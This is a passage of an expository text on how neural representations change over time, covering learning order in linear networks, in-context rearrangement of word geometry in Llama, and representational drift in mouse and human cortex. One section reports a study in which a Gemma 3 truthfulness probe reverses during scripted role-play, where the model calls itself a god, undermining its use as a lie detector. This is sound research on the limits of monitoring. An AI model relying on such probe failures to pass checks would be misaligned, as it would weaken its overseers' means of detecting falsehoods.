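Most comparisons between two systems use recordings from a single period in each, but activation patterns change over time. A network's patterns change while its weights are changing, and even after training, a language model produces different patterns for the same word at different points in a text. In brains, patterns can keep changing for weeks after an animal has mastered a task.

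### Training: broad distinctions before fine ones

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, who proved that linear networks with the smallest weights share a similarity matrix, also worked out the order in which such networks learn. If the weights start close to zero and the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, each link between inputs and outputs grows separately. Let s be the strength the task requires and a the strength learned so far. In suitable units of time,

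da/dt = 2a(s − a)

A link's strength a grows slowly while it is small, then faster, and stops growing when it reaches s. A link that starts at strength a₀ is half learned at time ln(s/a₀ − 1)/(2s), so links with larger s are learned first.

In the earlier task with one red and one purple sample, the link for what the samples share has strength 9, and the link for how they differ has strength 1. If both start at 0.01, the first is half learned at time 0.38 and the second at time 2.30.

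| Time | Shared link | Difference link | Cosine between the two patterns | Distance between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 8.10 | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.23 |
| End | 9 | 1 | 0.80 | 1.41 |

The activation patterns for the two items start at right angles, become almost parallel, and then separate. With more items, the strongest links usually distinguish broad groups, such as animals and plants, and weaker links distinguish narrower groups, such as birds and fish. The network therefore forms broad clusters first and splits them later.

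In nonlinear networks, the broad distinctions can fade from the last layer as it approaches neural collapse, as in Zhao and colleagues' small language models. Similarities between categories can therefore be clearer in that layer halfway through training than at the end.

The 2017 paper that introduced SVCCA compared layers of image networks during training with the same layers at the end, and found that those nearest the input reached their final form first.

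In language models, the training error falls almost steadily, but the geometry does not change in one direction. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) follows OLMo 2 and Pythia models through their checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. One of its measures, RankMe, estimates how many directions the patterns fill:

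RankMe = exp(−Σ p log p)

To get each p, divide one direction's singular value, which measures how far the patterns extend along that direction, by the sum of all the singular values. Ten directions with equal singular values give a score of 10. The red-and-purple network's score starts at 2, is about 1.2 at time 0.5 and ends at about 1.8.

In both families of language models, the number of directions falls, rises, then falls again, even in models with fewer than a billion parameters. The small linear network shows nothing like the second fall. RankMe doesn't measure which inputs are neighbours, so these results don't show how much the relative geometry changes in each phase.

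*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) tracks features during training using a crosscoder, a kind of sparse autoencoder that describes several checkpoints with one shared list of features. It also estimates how much each feature contributes to a task at each checkpoint. Some features emerge during training, some persist and others vanish. However, two autoencoders for the same layer can learn quite different features, so some of these apparent changes may come from the crosscoder rather than the model.

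Training on a new task can move old clusters even if the new data include none of the old examples. A training step on a new sample x′ changes a hidden unit's incoming weights by −ηδx′, where η is the step size and δ is how strongly the unit's total affects the error. For an old sample x, the unit's total then changes by

−ηδ(x′ · x)

Old patterns therefore tend to move most when their inputs overlap with the new ones. In the colour network, light intensities are never negative, so training on a new colour shifts the totals for nearly all the old colours. Two similar reds shift by similar amounts, so the red cluster may stay tight but move to where the output weights no longer give the answer "red". Training doesn't correct this if the training data contains no reds.

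Large models can keep much of their old arrangement, as Shang and colleagues found when CLIP received further training on ImageNet classes.

### Rearranging familiar words within one prompt

Once training ends, the weights stay fixed, but a word's activation pattern still depends on the text before it, as it did in Elman's small network. Context can even rearrange the patterns of familiar words. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025, *ICLR*) placed 16 unrelated words at random on a four-by-four grid. They took a random walk over the grid, always stepping to a neighbouring word, and gave the resulting list of words to Llama 3.1 8B without showing it the grid.

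Researchers averaged each word's patterns over the most recent 50 tokens and plotted the averages along the first two principal components. When the list of words was long enough, the averages in layer 26 formed a grid. In a similar test with words arranged in a ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6. In layer 26 they were nearly opposite each other, as they were on the ring.

Park and colleagues measured the fit with Dirichlet energy, which adds up the squared distances between the patterns of neighbouring words:

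E = Σ |hᵢ − hⱼ|², over all neighbouring words i and j

The energy fell as the list grew, and reached its minimum shortly before the model rapidly improved at choosing valid next words. The energy would also be zero if every word had the same pattern, but the plots show that the patterns were not all the same.

A model can learn a new arrangement and keep the old one. Llama's activations for the days of the week normally form a circle. When Park and colleagues put the days on a ring in scrambled order, the usual circle remained in the first two principal components, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. With enough context, the model still predicted according to the new order. A measure such as CKA, which depends mostly on the directions with the most variation, could miss much of this change.

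Park and colleagues suggest that the model infers the hidden structure and organises its patterns to match. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* offers a simpler explanation. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in the text. Some form induction circuits, which predict that B will follow A if it did so earlier in the text. Consecutive words in a random walk are always neighbours on the grid, so this rule gives valid answers without a map of the grid. Disabling these heads made the model much worse at the task.

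The grid-like arrangement could then be a by-product of heads that mix each word's pattern with the pattern of the word before it. Suppose ten words on a ring start with patterns of equal length, all at right angles. Adding half of each neighbour's pattern to each word's own makes the cosine 0.67 between neighbours, 0.17 between words two steps apart and 0 between all others, so mixing alone produces an arrangement that reflects the ring.

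Both explanations may be partly right. According to *Belief or Circuitry* (2026), Bigelow and colleagues found evidence in 2025 that models learn from context both through induction circuits and by updating an estimate of the underlying structure.

*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) tests whether models can use this arrangement for other tasks. It reproduces the rearrangement, then adds examples of a rule that links words at one position to words at another. Models often cannot apply what they have learned about positions to such a rule, so relative geometry can contain information that the model hardly uses. For some models and graphs, the arrangement forms early and then degrades.

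*Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) examines the path that activation patterns follow from one token to the next. In ordinary text and in walks on a grid, the path becomes straighter as context grows. In tasks where the prompt gives a few solved examples, the path doesn't straighten consistently.

### A probe fitted before the conversation

A probe fitted to short prompts can give the wrong answer later in a conversation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* tests this on Gemma 3 27B with yes/no questions. The researchers completed each question with both "Yes" and "No", and found a direction in activation space that separated true answers from false ones. With φ as an answer's score along this direction, they calculated

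margin = Σ [φ(true answer) − φ(false answer)]

over all questions in a set. A positive margin means that the probe tends to rank true answers above false ones, and a negative margin means the reverse.

The first probe's output reversed after a short exchange in which the user declared an "opposite day" and the model gave two wrong answers. The probe may have tracked the answer the model was supposed to give rather than the true one. The researchers then fitted a second probe that also worked on opposite day, and tested it during two scripted conversations, one in which the model discusses its own consciousness and another in which it promotes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god.

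The margin for general facts stayed roughly the same throughout both conversations, but the margin for questions about the topic became negative. The model's own answers changed too, and the table gives the percentage that were correct.

| Questions about | No conversation | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% | 95% | 95% |
| The model's identity | 90% | 87% | 63% |
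| Consciousness | 86% | 36% | not tested |
| Chakras | 78% | not tested | 0% |

True answers about science stayed on one side of the probe's direction, and false answers about chakras moved towards that side. The context therefore changed where answers on one topic lay relative to those on others, at least along this direction.

The researchers connect the change to role play. In a scripted debate between two models about whether they were conscious, the margin swung each time the speaker changed. Science-fiction stories had much less effect, even though one was about a language model becoming conscious. The change was weaker in a model with 12 billion parameters and small in one with 4 billion. The direction may always have tracked what the current character would call true. If so, the probe would still be measuring the same thing, but "factuality" was the wrong name for it.

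This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use a probe as a lie detector. Checking the probe on general facts during the conversation wouldn't expose the error, because it still classifies those correctly. Exposing it requires questions with known answers on the topic under discussion. Steering is also affected, since pushing activation patterns in the same direction sometimes had opposite effects on behaviour at different points in a conversation. However, the study covers only a few conversations, and asking the test questions may itself have changed the patterns.

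### Drift in living brains

Representational drift is a slow change in the stimuli that individual neurons respond to, while behaviour stays the same. Unlike ordinary variability, it accumulates, so two recordings of the response to the same stimulus become less alike as the time between them grows.

In *Dynamic reorganization of neuronal activity patterns in parietal cortex*, Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues (2017) followed neurons in five mice for about a month. The mice had already learned to run through a virtual T-shaped maze, where white or black walls at the start indicated which way to turn, and they continued to perform the task almost perfectly. On a given day, about 29% of active neurons carried information about the trial type, but only about 2% of these did so every day the researchers could identify them.

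Driscoll and colleagues also modelled each neuron's activity from the mouse's position, running speed and other variables. Over gaps of 10 to 20 days, this relationship stayed consistent in only about 7% of neurons. The mice needed this brain region for the task. In a separate group, suppressing its activity reduced performance from about 85% correct to just above chance.

Drift was even greater in the primary olfactory cortex, which processes smells. Schoonover, Ohashi and colleagues (2020), in *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex*, followed 379 neurons in six mice for 32 days, presenting four or eight odours every eight days. They compared how strongly each neuron responded to each odour on different occasions. Within a day, one set of responses accounted for 94% of the variance in another. This fell to 52% after eight days and 8% after 32 days. By then, the accuracy of a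 classifier trained on the first day's patterns was close to chance.

In mice, the pattern of brain activity for an odour turned by about 1.3 degrees a day on average. Drift was no slower for an odour the mice had learned to associate with an electric shock, although they kept trying to escape from that odour. Daily exposure to an odour slowed drift to 0.4 degrees a day, compared with 0.9 for unfamiliar odours, but this difference disappeared once daily exposure stopped.

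The drift probably arises largely within the cortex. *Stability and flexibility of odor representations in the mouse olfactory bulb* reports that responses in the olfactory bulb, which sends odour information to the cortex, stay relatively stable over months.

### Where relative geometry survives drift

*Representational drift in the mouse visual cortex* (Deitch, Rubin and Ziv, 2021) analysed recordings from six visual areas in mice that repeatedly watched the same short films. One dataset contained nearly 60,000 neurons, recorded in three sessions on different days, and the other nearly 100,000 from several brain regions, each recorded for a single session. Activity patterns drifted within minutes and continued to drift over days, as neurons changed how active they were and which moments of the films they responded to.

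Deitch and colleagues then correlated the pattern for each moment of a film with the patterns for all other moments. This table of similarities remained stable across days. It also differed between visual areas, so it did not simply reflect similarities between the film's images.

This is good evidence for shared geometry over time, but it comes from neurons pooled across many mice. Each distance in the pooled data combines contributions from all the mice, so independent changes in individual mice could partly cancel out, and the geometry within one mouse may be less stable.

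Human visual cortex shows a similar contrast. Eight people each viewed 9,000 to 10,000 photographs during 30 to 40 brain scans over a year. In the primary visual cortex, the response patterns gradually changed, but the dissimilarity matrices did not become less alike as the gap between scans grew.

This result is less surprising given the kind of drift in these scans. Most of it was a change in each voxel's baseline activity, which shifts the voxel's response to every image by about the same amount. Subtracting one image's pattern from another's removes this shift, so the Euclidean distances between patterns stay the same. Each voxel also pools hundreds of thousands of neurons, so independent changes in single neurons may have cancelled out.

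In the olfactory cortex, the similarities between responses to different odours changed. Schoonover and colleagues correlated the activity patterns for every pair of odours on each day, then compared these correlations across days. The difference grew with time and approached the level expected if the odour labels were shuffled.

The choice of stimuli may explain part of the disagreement. Schoonover and colleagues deliberately used four very different odours, which give only six pairwise distances. If the patterns for unrelated odours are all about equally far apart, small changes can reorder the distances, as with the prototypes in Townsend's small face networks. A film has many moments that look alike and many that don't, which gives its geometry a stronger structure. The olfactory study also covered a longer period.

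The amount of drift in visual cortex also depends on the stimulus. In *Stimulus-dependent representational drift in primary visual cortex*, Marks and Goard (2021) recorded from mice over weeks and found that responses to striped patterns were highly stable, while responses to films drifted progressively.

### How measurement error could imitate drift

Researchers can mistake one neuron for another when they match recordings from different days. If they got every match wrong, the pattern for each stimulus would seem to have changed completely, but the distances between patterns would stay the same because reordering neurons doesn't affect them. The error would therefore produce the combination of drifting neurons and stable geometry that several studies report.

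Deitch and colleagues found drift with two very different recording techniques, and still found it when they used another method to match neurons across days. They also found drift between repeats of a film within one session, where losing track of a neuron is less likely.

Schoonover and colleagues checked that they were tracking the same neurons by comparing the shapes of their electrical signals. A neuron's signal shapes on the first and last day had a typical correlation of 0.97, compared with 0.31 between different neurons. Responses to familiar and unfamiliar odours also drifted at different rates in the same neurons, whereas a tracking error should affect both. Their finding that relative geometry changed doesn't depend on matching neurons across days, because they calculated each day's table separately.

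Changes in behaviour could also look like drift. *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift*, published in July 2026, attributes part of measured drift to changes in how animals sample a stimulus. For example, a mouse that looks at a different part of the same film receives different input. *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity* cites recordings from flying bats in which differences in behaviour could account for the apparent drift. Deitch and colleagues found similar running speeds and pupil sizes across days but could not rule out gradual, unrecorded changes in behaviour.

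### How behaviour can survive drift

One explanation is that most drift happens in directions that don't affect the next brain area. If a neuron in that area applies a list of weights w to the pattern, and the pattern changes by d, the neuron's weighted total changes by w · d. This is zero whenever d is at right angles to w, as with the harmless differences between patterns in the colour network.

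Drift can have little effect on a readout even if it isn't coordinated across neurons. If the activity pattern of 1,000 neurons moves in a random direction, on average only a thousandth of the squared change lies along any one readout direction. Driscoll and colleagues found that neurons often gained or lost a preference for one type of trial, but only 4.7% switched to the opposite preference. A decoder fitted on one day therefore stayed above chance on later days, but its accuracy declined, so some of the drift did affect the readout.

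This mechanism keeps behaviour stable but does not necessarily preserve the relative geometry of the patterns. The patterns for two odours can move in different ignored directions, which changes the distance between them.

Another explanation is that the brain moves among equivalent solutions, like different weight settings that give a network the same outputs. If drift rotates all the patterns together and the readout weights change to match, the output and the distances between patterns stay the same. *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex*, from June 2026, notes that earlier recordings within single brain regions fit such rotations, and investigates whether different regions change together. Coordinated changes could help regions keep decoding each other's patterns.

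Ongoing learning could cause this drift. According to *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits*, Qin and colleagues proposed that drift arises from noisy Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between neurons that are active together. When many solutions work equally well, noise can move the network from one to another. Ratzon and colleagues instead proposed that the network slowly moves towards solutions in which fewer neurons are active.

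Artificial networks provide some evidence that noise contributes to drift. *The geometry of representational drift in natural and artificial neural networks* compares drift in mouse visual cortex with drift in networks that continue to train after learning a task. Randomly switching off units, as in dropout, reproduced the main features of the brain data better than other kinds of noise did. This makes it plausible that similar noise causes drift in brains, but doesn't show that it does.

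Drift may not require changes in the strength of connections. *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity* presents a model in which neurons become more or less excitable over time, while their connections keep them close to their original preferences. Models based on random changes in connections allow complete reversals of preference. Reversals were rare in Driscoll and colleagues' mice, which fits the excitability model better, but the task is a weak test because it had only two types of trial.

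How well a readout can adjust to drift depends on how the drift unfolds. Micou and O'Leary (2026), in *Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout*, found that drift in mouse parietal and visual cortex does not behave like small random changes accumulating steadily in all neurons. When a few neurons change abruptly and most stay the same, the readout can use the stable majority to identify the stimulus and adjust its weights for the rest. Their simulations show that such a readout could work, but not that the brain uses one.

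Animals can also learn something new without disrupting what they already know. Driscoll and colleagues taught two of their mice to respond to two further wall patterns. Neurons that responded to the new patterns were more likely than others to have recently responded to the old ones, yet the mice still performed well on the old task, and their neural activity drifted no faster from day to day than before. These mice kept practising the old task, unlike the colour network that trains without any reds.
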